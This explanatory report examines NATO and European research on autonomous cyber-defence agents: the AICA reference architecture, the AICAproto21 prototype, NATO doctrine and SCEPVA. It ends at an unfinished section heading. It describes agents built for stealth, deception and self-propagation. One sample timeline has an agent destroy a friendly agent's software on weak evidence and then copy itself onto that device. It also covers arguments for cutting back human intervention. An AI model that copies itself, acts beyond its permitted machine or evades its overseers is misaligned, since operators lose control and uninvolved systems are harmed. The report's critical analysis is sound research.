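# Autonomous cyber-defence agents in NATO and European defence research, and how far they could serve attack

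## The organisations, the basic terms and the defensive framing

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that monitors a computer or network, decides how to respond to an intrusion and carries out the response without waiting for a human. NATO research groups, the European Union's defence fund and several national defence laboratories are developing such agents, mainly for situations where no human analyst can step in fast enough, such as when a drone is out of radio contact or intruders are on many of a headquarters' machines at once. The best-known design is the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). The NATO research group IST-152 set it out as a reference architecture, a common blueprint of functions and data from which different nations can build compatible agents.

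Almost all of this work is labelled "defensive", which fairly describes what the sponsors ask for. The label is a less reliable guide to what the results could do, because an intruder's software also has to make sense of a machine, choose a next step and act unsupervised.

### Who does the research

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) is the alliance's network for shared defence research. The STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) traces it back to an aerospace advisory group of 1952. More than 5,000 scientists, engineers and researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry now take part, under eight scientific and technical committees, according to the STO's *2024 NATO STO Highlights*. The committees create technical teams for a fixed period and a specific piece of research. A task group, such as IST-152, is one type of team. Member and partner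 nations choose which activities to join, as the STO's *2021 CPoW Report* (2021) explains. The members of a task group therefore have jobs elsewhere, and they take what they learn back to the laboratories and ministries that sent them.

The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn is a permanent institution with a looser tie to NATO. Estonia hosts it as "framework nation", and NATO accredited it in 2008, according to the alliance's list of such centres. NATO's *Centres of Excellence*, a page archived in 2013, states that the alliance does not directly fund these centres and that they sit outside its command structure. Sponsoring nations provide the money and the staff, whose salaries they pay, according to a description of the general model by CMDR COE, a sister centre for crisis management. In Tallinn each sponsoring nation has one vote on the steering committee,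 which approves the budget and the yearly programme of work. CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision* adds that like-minded states outside NATO can join as contributing participants, as Ukraine has. The centre does research, teaches courses and issues publications that do not bind the alliance. It also runs exercises, including Crossed Swords, in which the trainees play the attackers.

Two NATO bodies matter as potential users of autonomous cyber-defence agents. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), one of the alliance's two strategic commands, develops concepts, runs experiments and coordinates the centres of excellence. It also runs Cyber Coalition, which its *NATO Cyber Coalition 2025* (2025) describes as the alliance's premier cyber-defence exercise. The NATO Communications and Information Agency buys, operates and protects the alliance's own networks, so it would be the most natural user of a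 working defence agent.

The European Commission manages the European Defence Fund (EDF), a European Union programme that pays groups of companies and research institutes from several countries to develop defence technology together. Its projects include AIDA, which aims to build a deployable defence agent. Many countries, but not all, take part in both NATO and the EDF. Norway is in NATO and takes part in the EDF from outside the EU, while Britain is only in NATO.

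National laboratories do much of the hands-on work. Dstl is the British defence ministry's science laboratory. FOI in Sweden and FFI in Norway are government defence research institutes. TNO in the Netherlands is an independent applied-research organisation with a large defence branch, and Fraunhofer FKIE, near Bonn, belongs to Germany's Fraunhofer network of applied-research institutes. These laboratories can use the same expertise for a NATO task group, an EU project and their own ministry. Their ministries have interests beyond protecting networks, which is one reason a single project's mandate is a weak guide to where its results will be used.

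### Agents, autonomy, red and blue

In computing, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. A virus scanner that quarantines every file matching a list of known malware is automated, because its programmers fixed both the trigger and the response in advance. Autonomous software has to choose what to do. If an infected computer also runs a ship's navigation display, for example, an autonomous agent might disconnect the machine from the network, kill one process and leave the rest running, or watch a little longer. It would choose based on its estimate of the threat and of what the crew can do without. The distinction between automated and autonomous is one of degree, and vendors use the word "autonomous" loosely.

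How much freedom NATO would give such software remains open. In March 2026 NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) published *Cyberspace Warfare Development and Experimentation Campaign*, which answers questions from companies that wanted to propose experiments. One company asked whether ACT had set limits on the defensive operations that software carries out after its link to a human supervisor fails. ACT deferred the question until after it chooses a supplier. But it agreed to provide simulated rules of engagement, if an experiment needed them, to separate the steps that software may take alone from those that a human must confirm.

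The terms red and blue come from military wargaming, where red is the enemy. A red agent is the automated attacker in a simulated network, and a blue agent is the automated defender. The two often compete on a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines used for training and tests. A blue agent usually needs a red one to practise against, so a defensive project can have attack software without intending to use it on anyone.

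### Defensive, offensive and the ground between

NATO's vocabulary for real operations comes from its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (AJP-3.20, 2020). ACT still referred companies to this public edition in 2026, when one asked for the alliance's doctrine on offensive cyber operations. The doctrine defines a defensive cyberspace operation as "defensive actions in or through cyberspace to preserve friendly freedom of action in cyberspace". An offensive cyberspace operation consists of actions that "project power to create effects which achieve military objectives". The commander's intent and objectives determine which type an operation is. The defensive definition is partly circular because it uses the word "defensive", and the rest of it describes a purpose.

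Writing on cyber security often uses the phrase "active defence" for defence that goes beyond monitoring and blocking, for example by deceiving an intruder or destroying the intruder's software. Active defence is not one of the two types. Some of it is plainly defensive under AJP-3.20, and some is hard to classify.

An agent on a headquarters server finds a malicious program that is taking orders from a remote computer. Deleting the program would be defence by any definition, because the agent would be acting on a machine it has permission to protect and the result corresponds to "neutralise" in NATO's list of effects, which means making malicious code permanently unable to do further harm to the system.

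The agent could also plant a decoy, a document with false contents, where the intruder will look. The decoy has no effect outside the headquarters while it stays on the server, but it is meant to be taken. If the other side copies it and bases plans on its false figures, the effect resembles another entry on the list, "manipulate", which includes compromising the integrity of an adversary's information. If the file sends a signal back when someone opens it, the agent has caused activity on a computer that NATO has no authority to interfere with.

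The agent could also disable the computer that is giving the orders. The motive may be the same as for deletion, to stop the intrusion, so this could still count as defence by purpose, but its effect is to disrupt or destroy somebody else's system. That system may not even belong to the attacker, because intruders often work through machines hijacked from uninvolved owners.

The doctrine deals with this by using purpose to classify an operation as defensive or offensive, and location to decide who may carry it out. NATO must go through a separate arrangement with its member states for any effect outside its own networks and those it has permission to enter, whether the intent is defensive or offensive. Location is the easier test for agent designers to apply, because engineers can restrict a program to a list of permitted machines, but a routine for shutting down a process contains no information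 about why someone wants it stopped.

### How a defensive alliance uses offensive effects

NATO's *Deterrence and defence* page, updated in December 2025, describes NATO as a defensive alliance and includes cyber capabilities in its deterrence and defence posture. According to the Atlantic Council, NATO itself does not conduct offensive cyber operations but accepts that Allies may conduct them in support of the alliance's defensive operations. The Record reported that NATO's joint forces conduct only defensive cyber operations in peacetime.

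The division of labour arose because members were building offensive capabilities while NATO had a mandate to protect networks. The Cipher Brief dates the problem to at least 2013, when Britain announced that it was developing a full range of military cyber capabilities, including the ability to strike. NATO responded with a mechanism called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA). The alliance agreed the mechanism's principles in October 2017 and a framework for applying them in May 2018.

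Under SCEPVA, a NATO commander asks for an effect, such as cutting an enemy headquarters' communications for a given period. Each member state decides case by case whether to offer to produce it. If a state offers, it plans and carries out the operation itself, with its own people and tools and under its own command, in keeping with international law and its national laws. NATO's Cyberspace Operations Centre coordinates so that the effect fits the rest of the campaign. As a general rule, states provide these effects only within an operation that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing political body, has approved, and any exception needs the Council's express consent. *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), from C2COE, the alliance-accredited centre for command and control, defends the arrangement as pragmatic because states will not give up sovereign cyber capabilities.

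Their reluctance has technical as well as political grounds. A cyber weapon tends to depend on a weakness that the target does not know about, and NATO warns in its doctrine that unwanted disclosure of adversaries' vulnerabilities, or of the methods for exploiting them, may spoil future operations. NATO also warns that an adversary can capture a tool, re-engineer it and use it against other targets or its originator. This second warning applies with some force to any agent that a defender leaves running on a machine an enemy may later control.

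SCEPVA therefore lets NATO call its own cyber work defensive while acknowledging that the alliance also uses offence when it fights. The label offers limited reassurance, because the member states that hold the offensive capability also supply the scientists for STO task groups, the sponsors for Tallinn and the national laboratories. SCEPVA governs the use of effects in alliance operations and does not control where research goes. If a nation adapted a component from a shared defensive project for attack, it would do so under national authority and probably in secret, and NATO would receive at most the effect.

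### Pressure on the defensive posture

NATO's defensive posture is under debate. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, described the alliance as rather reactive on cyber in a *Financial Times* interview that other outlets reported around 1 December 2025. The Kyiv Independent quotes him as saying that "being proactive instead of reactive is something that we are thinking about". He added that a pre-emptive strike could in some circumstances count as defensive action, but conceded that this was some distance from how NATO normally thinks and behaves.

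Some coverage went further than the quotations support. LaPresse (2025) opened its report by saying that NATO was considering a preventive strike on Russia, but Admiral Dragone described an idea under study and made a point about definitions. The Military Committee advises the North Atlantic Council and cannot change policy by itself. The main obstacle, noted by the Polish defence outlet Defence24 and acknowledged by Dragone, is that the Council decides unanimously, so a more offensive posture would need the agreement of all 32 Allies. The remark about definitions still matters because, if a first strike can be defensive, the test of purpose excludes very little and any limit depends almost entirely on the test of place.

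At a conference in Warsaw in May 2026, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, spoke of an "ongoing discussion" about how the alliance should adjust its posture. Defence24's *NATO allies rethink cyber posture amid growing attacks* reports that NATO wants to go beyond resilience and impose consequences on attackers, which it can do in various ways. On the same panel, General Karol Molenda, commander of Poland's cyber forces, acknowledged that Poland has teams ready for offensive operations if its politicians decide to use them.

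Individual states are moving towards proactive cyber operations faster than the alliance. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Dutch defence ministry's cyber strategy of October 2025 announced a shift from reactive to proactive operations, and the ministry said it was already infiltrating hacker groups' systems. CEPA has also published an argument that NATO's posture remains weak and passive and that a handful of members carry the burden of offence for the rest. If more Allies accept that view, demand for offensive tools will grow in countries that already take part in defensive agent research. Whether they would want to use parts of a defence agent for offence is a technical question.

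NATO is also spending more on cyber defence. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*, reported the increase on 2 December 2026 and described the alliance using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), a Ukrainian account relayed from other outlets, says annual spending rose from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. It links the rise to Ellermann-Kingombe's warning that AI could cut the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it from years to hours or even minutes. It also says NATO insists on human control over AI systems, which may be hard to reconcile with a threat that could develop within minutes.

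A budget for protecting networks can grow tenfold simply because the networks need more protection, so the spending figure is not evidence of a turn to offence. The increase does mean more work on software that finds weaknesses quickly, and a weakness that a defender finds in a widely used product is usually present in other people's copies too.

The question is therefore how much of the code, trained models, training environments, knowledge and staff behind a defence agent could serve an attack, and how much further work that would take. The answer may differ sharply between components, and it depends on how the agents work as well as on what their sponsors intend.

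## How NATO's reference design for a defence agent works

IST-152 began work in September 2016. Its members came from military laboratories, universities and companies in several NATO countries, including the US Army Research Laboratory, the French defence company Thales and the CCDCOE in Tallinn. The group published an initial design in March 2018 and a major revision in September 2019. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) set out the functions such an agent would need, the data it would hold and how information would move between them. They did not build the agent, and they presented much of the design as hypothesis. As far as they knew, no agent with these abilities existed.

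In October 2017 the group held a workshop in Prague on agents that might change how both cyber offence and defence are conducted, according to *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018). One of the eight questions the participants singled out was how to ensure that an agent would not take undesirable destructive actions.

### The situation the design assumes

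The group narrowed the problem to one military platform, such as a vehicle, ship or drone, with computers connected to its sensors and controls. It assumed that at least one of those computers was already compromised, or suspected to be. This was realistic, because US government auditors had found that nearly all the major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission. Kott and colleagues did not expect an agent to keep intruders out in most cases, so its work begins after they are in.

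In conventional cyber defence, sensors send data to a central site, where analysts with powerful tools look for malware and correct problems remotely. This requires a working link, but in battle the enemy may jam it, or the platform may keep radio silence to avoid detection. The crew are unlikely to have the skill or time to take over, and a drone has no crew, so the platform must carry defensive software that can act without instructions.

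Speed is a separate argument for autonomy. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) argues that defences must react at the pace of the systems under attack, which is faster than people can make complicated decisions. It proposes autonomous agents to protect weapons, communications and command systems in combat, but would leave office networks, and command systems in peacetime, to operations centres with human staff.

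The isolation argument justifies letting the agent act alone only while the link is down, but the speed argument justifies it even when a human is available. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, has since extended the case to civilian machines such as self-driving cars, partly because there will never be enough experts to guard them all.

The agent has a fairly narrow job, which is to find and defeat malware. Kott and colleagues contrast this with the systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. Those systems searched software for vulnerabilities and repaired them, whereas an AICA does not need to discover unknown vulnerabilities.

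### The decision loop

The agent has five core components that run in a loop. Each pass starts with what the group calls percepts, which are single items of information such as a file system change or a signal that someone has opened a decoy web page. The agent uses these to infer the state of its surroundings, which it never knows completely. It then looks for a plan, a sequence of actions that should lead to a better state.

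| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Logs, network traffic and system measurements; data on the agent's own memory and functions | Cleaned and combined data in a common format |
| World state identification | The cleaned data; learned patterns of normal and abnormal states | An estimate of the current state, and a trigger for planning if it looks anomalous or risky |
| Planning | The problem state; a repertoire of possible actions | Candidate plans with predicted results |
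| Action selection | The candidate plans; the agent's goals; technical constraints | One executable plan |
| Action execution | The executable plan; the technical configuration of the system | Changes to the system, with reports on their success and their effects |

**Sensing** is hard to do in secret. To read a file or a log, the agent has to ask the operating system, and malware in control of the machine may intercept the request. Where stealth matters, Kott and colleagues therefore want the agent to take readings only when it needs them, although this could cut it off from outside orders. The agent also cleans the data it receives from friendly agents and headquarters, because an enemy may try to feed it false or useless information.

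**World state identification** compares the cleaned data with a baseline of normal behaviour. This should be easier on army equipment than in an office, since most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters. The component also sorts processes and files into friendly and hostile, and checks whether the agent is running inside a virtual machine or a debugger, where an enemy might be studying how it works.

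**Planning** uses two functions. A(s) takes the current state s and returns the actions feasible in it. W(s, a) takes a state and an action and returns the states that could follow, possibly with a probability for each. Suppose a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and an unfamiliar radio transmission has appeared. A(s) might return three options: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. For the radio option, W(s, a) might return a state in which a weapon malfunctions.

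The agent then applies both functions to each predicted state and repeats the process, which produces a tree whose branches are candidate plans. With three actions in every state and two possible outcomes for each action, the tree has six branches after one step and more than 60 million after ten. The group acknowledges that the agent would have to prune it. Designers could build both functions from rules or trained neural networks and load them before the mission.

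**Action selection** scores the plans against the agent's goals. Each goal is a function that rates how well a predicted state fulfils it. The relative importance of the goals can change with the mission. If a parked vehicle comes under a familiar attack that its updated software will repel, identifying the attacker may matter most, so the agent plants a fake password file to see whether the intruder opens it. If the vehicle is fighting and a system file has changed, restoring the file from a backup is the better choice. In an emergency, the component takes one of the first plans it receives instead of waiting for more.

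**Action execution** runs with administrator privileges, which give it nearly complete control of the machine. It can install and remove software, manage user accounts, scan for viruses and route a service's traffic through itself for inspection. It then makes two checks. Execution monitoring checks whether the agent carried out an action correctly, and effects monitoring checks whether the surroundings changed as intended. In one of the group's sample episodes, the agent deletes an unexpected file and confirms that it has gone, but then observes traffic to the enemy's controllers, which shows that the intruder is still there. If either check finds a problem, the agent adjusts the plan.

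The repertoire also includes active defence. Most of the listed measures are decoys, such as fake files and services, attribution, or covert communication between agents. But Kott and colleagues write that the component should be capable of "annoyance, attribution, and, under some circumstances, even attack". They do not specify the circumstances, or whose machine the attack would affect. They also list leaving behind a file with a "poison pill" as an example action, without explaining it.

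### Stored knowledge, learning and cooperation

Four data services supply the loop. The world model describes the agent, the system it defends and the likely threats, covering both healthy and degraded conditions. The current state and history service records how far the situation is from what it should be and how it got there. The world dynamics service stores patterns of change, each with a confidence estimate, so that the planner can predict an action's effects. The fourth service stores the goals.

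The agent can compute this knowledge itself or receive it from outside. Computing it makes the agent larger and requires more processing power, so malware can detect the agent more easily. Receiving it requires periodic contact with a base. Either way, the world model may contain the defended system's known vulnerabilities and a map of its friendly agents, and an enemy who captured a working agent might obtain both.

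Learning matters because enemy malware changes. The agent records its experience as episodes, each a sequence of actions and percepts with a value for the resulting state. In the simplest of the group's sketches, the agent looks for a past episode that matches its latest actions. For example, if it has taken actions 13 and 76 and needs a state with a value of at least 0.75, it may find an episode with actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 and a value of 0.83. It then carries out actions 6 and 52. A second sketch replaces the search with a neural network, which takes in recent actions and percepts and estimates the value of each possible next action. In the example given, the estimates are 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, so the agent picks the third action.

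Both methods depend on somebody assigning sensible values. The group gives an example in which experts score each percept for how strongly it suggests enemy activity and the agent adds up the scores, but the group itself describes this as not really workable. A third approach would let the agent learn the values too. That would make the agent more flexible but give the people who deploy it less control over its goals.

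The group left open how much an agent should learn during a mission. It might learn nothing and rely on what its owners loaded beforehand, or gather information for later use without changing its behaviour. With full learning, its knowledge and even its goals would change during the mission. Because learning changes an agent after its owners have tested it, Kott and colleagues call for new ways to certify agents after training. They also warn, for example, that an agent whose requests to headquarters usually go unanswered could learn to stop asking.

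The collaboration component lets agents find each other, prove their identities and exchange information. An agent can accept a request, reject it or propose an alternative. If one agent warns another that they are both running a malicious service, the second can stop the service at once, finish its current plan first, ask for help or ignore the warning. Similarly, an agent that is unsure about a suspicious application can ask headquarters whether to delete it, and decides for itself if no reply comes.

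The design gives less detail on the remaining support functions. Goals management would decide when outsiders may overrule an agent's goals and how those goals should differ between combat and idle periods. The architecture includes self-assurance but does not yet define it. Stealth and security covers the agent's protection, but Release 2.0 does not describe how the agent would monitor its own security. All three functions are on the group's long list of research challenges.

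### One agent or several

The group describes three ways to turn the architecture into software and recommends none of them. Designers could split the functions among specialised agents, so that one senses, another plans and another acts. That keeps each program small, but losing one agent interrupts the whole process, and heavy traffic between the agents may be hard to hide. Designers could instead deploy a swarm of complete agents that respond to an attack collectively, although it is unclear how the swarm would reach a good decision. Or they could give each system one complete agent that defends that system and communicates with other agents only when necessary.

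A related choice is whether one agent commands the others. In a centralised arrangement, a master agent evaluates all the data and commands client agents on the platform's other computers. The clients can be simple scripts, or full copies of the master that can replace it. In a peer-to-peer group, the agents share information and negotiate how to divide the tasks. Losing one agent doesn't disable the group, and an agent cut off from the rest can keep protecting its part of the system. However, communication and coordination are more complicated than in the centralised arrangement.

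The choice between a master agent and a peer-to-peer group affects human control as well as resilience. A supervisor who can reach a master agent can direct the whole system through it, but so could an enemy who took it over. A peer-to-peer group has no equivalent point of control.

### Requirements and limits on action

Some of the group's requirements would suit any security product. The following ones, from Kott and colleagues, bear most directly on what else an agent could do:

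- **Persistence and stealth.** The agent stays on the platform and minimises the chance that malware will detect its presence or activity. It must be able to work on a machine the enemy has already compromised.
- **Deception.** It uses camouflage to protect itself and decoys to mislead and delay the intruder.
- **Destructive action.** It can delete or quarantine software and data on its own decision, after weighing risks and benefits and within specified rules of engagement. The group allows such actions only on the computer where the agent resides.
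- **Autonomous learning.** It learns about enemy malware both during operations and between them.
- **Self-propagation.** It should be able to move or copy itself to another friendly computer, but only under exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity.
- **Human override.** A human controller can observe, direct and modify its actions when the need arises and circumstances permit.

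Theron and colleagues add that if an agent might harm the system it protects, it should call a supervisor or switch to a fail-safe mode, and destroy itself if nothing else works.

The restriction to the agent's own computer is the clearest limit in the design. It is stricter than NATO's doctrine, which permits defensive action throughout the networks NATO is authorised to enter. But the group states the restriction among its assumptions and leaves it out of the formal requirement on destructive action, which mentions only rules of engagement. The architecture also has no separate component to enforce it. The agent receives rules as goals and policies that guide how it selects actions, so the restriction would probably be a setting that the owner could change.

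Self-propagation needs a similar reading. The conditions limit when and where the agent may copy itself, but they presuppose that it can. (An appendix on how an agent's purpose affects its capabilities deals mostly with practical limits such as power and connectivity.)

### A military vehicle under attack

The group's main example is an attack on a parked vehicle during routine maintenance. The vehicle has a management system that controls driving, a battle management system that handles orders and status reports, and a communications system. Each system has its own agent, and the agents work as peers.

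**Infection.** Someone has already put malware on the maintenance team's equipment. When the team connects the equipment, the malware moves into the vehicle management system. The agent there logs the file transfers and configuration changes but does not recognise an attack, because maintenance normally involves both.

**Reconnaissance.** After the team disconnects its equipment, the malware analyses the vehicle's internal traffic and searches for the battle management system. The agent in the vehicle management system detects this unexpected probing and alerts the other agents. The system starts running diagnostics, and headquarters receives a notice that the vehicle may not be fully ready.

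The malware detects the diagnostics and moves into the battle management system. The agent there detects that a configuration file has changed outside scheduled maintenance and starts more diagnostics. At headquarters, another agent detects the growing number of alerts and requests a status report from the vehicle's agents. The malware then tries to take over a radio channel but fails, because the agent in the communications system has already received two warnings and set the system to refuse configuration changes made without special privileges.

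**Recovery.** The agents isolate their systems from one another and begin automated recovery. The maintenance team finds the malware, and the agents identify the chain of events and the probable source from the logs.

This case is much easier than the one the design is meant for, because the vehicle can still reach headquarters, trained people are nearby and nobody is shooting. The agents here log, warn, refuse changes and isolate, which shows how much they could achieve without destroying anything. They succeed mostly by cooperating, since the radio channel is safe only because warnings from two other systems arrived in time.

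Kott and colleagues explain sensing with a second version, in which the agents do worse. The malware arrives in the same way but stays inactive until the vehicle is on the battlefield. The agents notice an odd connection to the battle management system and then a breach of its integrity. They also detect the attempt to compromise the communications system, but not that it succeeded. By the time they are most confident that the vehicle management system is compromised, the vehicle has begun to malfunction.

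### Twenty-eight seconds

Appendix A, from a journal article by Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Alexander Kott, gives a timeline for an agent that cannot contact anyone. The agent, Blue-17, defends one device, possibly as small as an Android phone, in a military network. Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend other devices, and Red-35 is the enemy's malware.

| Elapsed time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Red-35 gets onto Blue-17's device unnoticed |
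| 0.2 seconds | Red-35 begins to operate, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 seconds | Blue-17 asks its command node for instructions |
| 3 seconds | With no answer, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 seconds | Both receive the message |
| 10 seconds | No reply has arrived, and Blue-17 chooses another course of action |
| 12 seconds | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
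| 23 seconds | A reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature |
| 28 seconds | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 seconds | Blue-17 puts a copy of itself on Blue-23's device |

The durations illustrate the order of events, not the speed of any real system, but they still show the intended timescale. Waiting for advice takes up almost ten of the first twelve seconds. Blue-17 gives its command node less than three seconds to answer. That might be enough for an automated node but would barely let a human analyst read the alert, so human control on this timescale means deciding in advance what the agent may do.

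Blue-17 cannot confirm that Red-35 is hostile, so it confines the program to a decoy environment and watches it. It treats Blue-23 more harshly on less evidence. An invalid signature shows that a message is not authentic or was changed on the way, but neither proves that Blue-23 is compromised. An enemy who understood the rule could forge a reply with an invalid signature and trick one friendly agent into destroying another.

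The last two steps also take Blue-17 beyond its own computer, to Blue-23's device. That device is friendly, and the software that manages agents on it authorises the replacement after a cryptographic check. Even so, either the example breaks the limit on destructive action, or the limit has an exception that the group did not write down. The mismatch may be there because the appendix began as a separate article.

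De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott recognise the danger of software that copies itself, and mention the Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet, and Stuxnet, which spread beyond its intended target. They suggest safeguards such as requiring a certain number of other nodes to approve an agent's move, and automatic removal or self-destruction if the agent finds itself outside its network. They note that these ideas need more research. Approval from other nodes would be hard to get in the scenario, where Blue-17 cannot get a timely answer from anyone.

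### Harm to friendly systems

Kott and colleagues accept that an agent may break the computer it is defending, disable important software or delete important data. They say commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

Under this comparison, the agent should act when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the threat is real, L is the loss the action would prevent and C is the harm the action would do. As the group argues, combat makes L larger, but it also makes C larger, because a radio that a parked vehicle can spare may be vital under fire. The argument therefore supports action in some emergencies and restraint in others, depending on estimates that the architecture does not show how to make. Later research builds the trade-off into the agent's objective. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous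 Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a common approach in which each defensive action carries a penalty, typically in proportion to the disruption it causes, though someone still has to choose the values.

Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* that autonomous defence is essential because manual defences may be unable to respond in real time at the scale required. By the time people detect and repair a breach, the damage has happened. They treat the risk that autonomy introduces as a problem to manage.

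Kott acknowledges that the agent is dangerous, calling it "essentially a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw", but he doubts that letting a human step in would help. He compares this to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears in the road. A passenger who rarely drives any more is likely to do worse than the car. Cyber defence is even harder for people, because the events are so brief and the volume of data is so large. Kott prefers to have humans shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, training data, rules and tests, and correct it afterwards rather than interrupt it while it acts.

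The analogy holds only if the agent responds to attacks better than a person would, which needs testing and may vary with the type of attack. Even if people have a poor record of intervening in split seconds, they could still be asked to approve slower or more drastic steps. In the Appendix A timeline, Blue-17 had confined Red-35 by the twelfth second, and nothing in the scenario shows that it had to destroy Blue-23's software when it did.

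### The dispute over "good viruses"

The argument over defensive programs that copy themselves between computers is an old one. Bontchev's 1990s paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* collected objections to beneficial viruses from members of an online forum. The main technical objections were that the author loses control once the program spreads, that errors are very hard to correct once there are many copies, and that a non-replicating program could usually do the same job. Users also objected to changes being made to their machines without permission, and an attacker could modify a good virus to carry something malicious.

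Kott and colleagues reply that these criticisms do not apply to an AICA. They do not consider it a virus because it spreads only under explicit conditions, between computers whose owners have authorised it. They add that it is only for military use, where they think the concerns about good viruses do not apply. In their view, commanders must again weigh any drawbacks against the death or destruction the enemy could cause without an agent. In 2023 Kott repeated the point about conditions but not the one about military use, which would have been hard to maintain in a chapter that also proposes agents for cars and industrial robots.

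Bontchev did not reject all self-replicating programs, which supports the argument that replication can be acceptable under certain conditions. He thought such a program could be acceptable if the machine's owner invited it, if program and machine proved their identities to each other cryptographically, and if the default was not to spread. It should also be self-contained and leave other software unmodified. Blue-17 moves to another device in roughly this way, since the receiving device already has software for hosting agents and checks an agent's credentials before accepting it. Prior authorisation answers most of the objections about consent.

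This does less to answer the other objections. The agent is needed because communications may be jammed, but jamming would also prevent its owners from recalling a faulty copy or sending a correction. Replication may not be necessary, because a clean copy stored on each device in advance could replace a damaged agent. Misuse is the most serious objection for a military system. The conditions on spreading are part of the software and its surrounding checks, so an enemy who captured the agent, or an owner with different aims, could try to alter them.

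### Trust

Commanders have to trust the agent before they will let it act alone. Kott expects trust to grow slowly, as people watch an agent over many incidents and see that it does the right things for the right reasons. Designers can help by having it report what it did, what information it used and how it decided.

Reporting to a supervisor conflicts with the agent's need to stay hidden, because malware on the same machine might detect the messages. The agent must also deceive its enemies but never its operators or fellow agents, a requirement that Theron and colleagues include in their definition of trustworthiness. It can meet this requirement only if it identifies friend and foe correctly. If the agent learns during operations, a good record partly reflects an earlier version of the program.

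Trust between agents is a harder technical problem. Kott and colleagues propose a secure chip in each device that measures the software when it starts, so that other agents can check it for tampering. The chip cannot detect an attack that alters the software afterwards. Agents could also score one another's reputations by behaviour, but a compromised agent could supply misleading information and corrupt what the rest of the group learns. Kott and colleagues conclude that AICAs will need new techniques for checking each component while it runs, and new learning methods that can withstand a compromised agent.

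## What happened when the NATO design was built and tested

IST-152 produced only a design, and commanders cannot learn to trust an agent that nobody has built. As the project ended, Théron and Kott wrote in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) that the group now had to prepare the way for an industry working group that would speed up the research. According to Kott, an AICA International Working Group later formed to continue the work. Its lead, Nate Evans, works at Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory that has helped develop such agents with international partners since 2017.

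### AICAproto21

The working group spent 2021 building a prototype, AICAproto21, to demonstrate to the NATO Communications and Information Agency. It was the first software to follow the AICA architecture. Benjamin Blakely and three colleagues at Argonne describe it in a chapter of Kott's research collection *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (2023). The group aimed for the smallest version that would show the parts working together, and postponed the harder problems of detection, learning and cooperation.

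To save time, the group built the prototype mostly from well-known open-source software. The agent ran in four containers, packages that each hold a program with everything it needs and keep it separate from other programs on the machine. One held the group's own code and a web interface for a human operator, another handed out tasks, and the other two were databases. The group divided its code into six small programs, which it called micro-agents: a loader for settings, a decision-making engine, a behaviour engine that determined which actions were acceptable, a knowledge base, a collaboration program that dealt with outside systems, and a learning program.

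Four more containers simulated the agent's surroundings. They held a web server to defend, an attacker, an intrusion detection system that checked network traffic for known signs of attack, and a honeypot, which is a decoy computer.

The demonstration used a single attack, a port scan, which probes a computer to find out what services it offers. A scan does no damage, but intruders often start with one. A human operator launched the scan, and the detection system recognised it and wrote an alert to a file. The collaboration program read the alert and passed it to the decision-making engine, which looked up the available responses in the knowledge base. The only response, for this or any other alert, was to redirect the source to the honeypot, a decoy that imitated a network storage device. The behaviour engine approved this, as it approved everything that would not cut the prototype's own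 internal communications. The agent then logged in to the web server and added the attacker's address to a list. For the next five minutes, anyone connecting from that address reached the honeypot instead of the web page.

AICAproto21 carried out the redirection without human approval, but its trigger and response were fixed, so it was automated rather than autonomous. A false alarm would have shut a legitimate user out of the server for five minutes. Shouhuai Xu, who wrote the chapter on development challenges in Kott's book, warns that attackers may exploit false alarms. If agents quarantine computers automatically and raise too many false alarms, an attacker can cause them to disable the network they protect.

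The prototype left out most of the blueprint's ambitious features. It worked from the alert alone, without estimating the state of the whole system, and took the first approved action without comparing possible plans. The learning program was an empty placeholder, and the prototype included no cooperation between agents.

The agent was also never tested against the malware that an AICA is meant to fight. In the demonstration, the attacker was still outside, and the agent ran separately from the server it was defending.

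Blakely's team tested the prototype only on Linux with standard processors, and doubted that a set of containers would fit on a small drone. They considered rewriting the agent as one lighter program, or placing "patrol agents" at key points in a network instead of on every machine. They hoped to extend the work to malware, active defence, industrial equipment, weapons platforms and satellites.

The working group published the code under an open-source licence, so anyone can download it, change it and use it in proprietary products. An attacker would gain little from the 2021 version, which combines widely available software with one fixed defensive rule. The test environment may be more useful to others, because researchers can try destructive actions in it and then rebuild it.

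### The Cyber Coalition experiment of 2022

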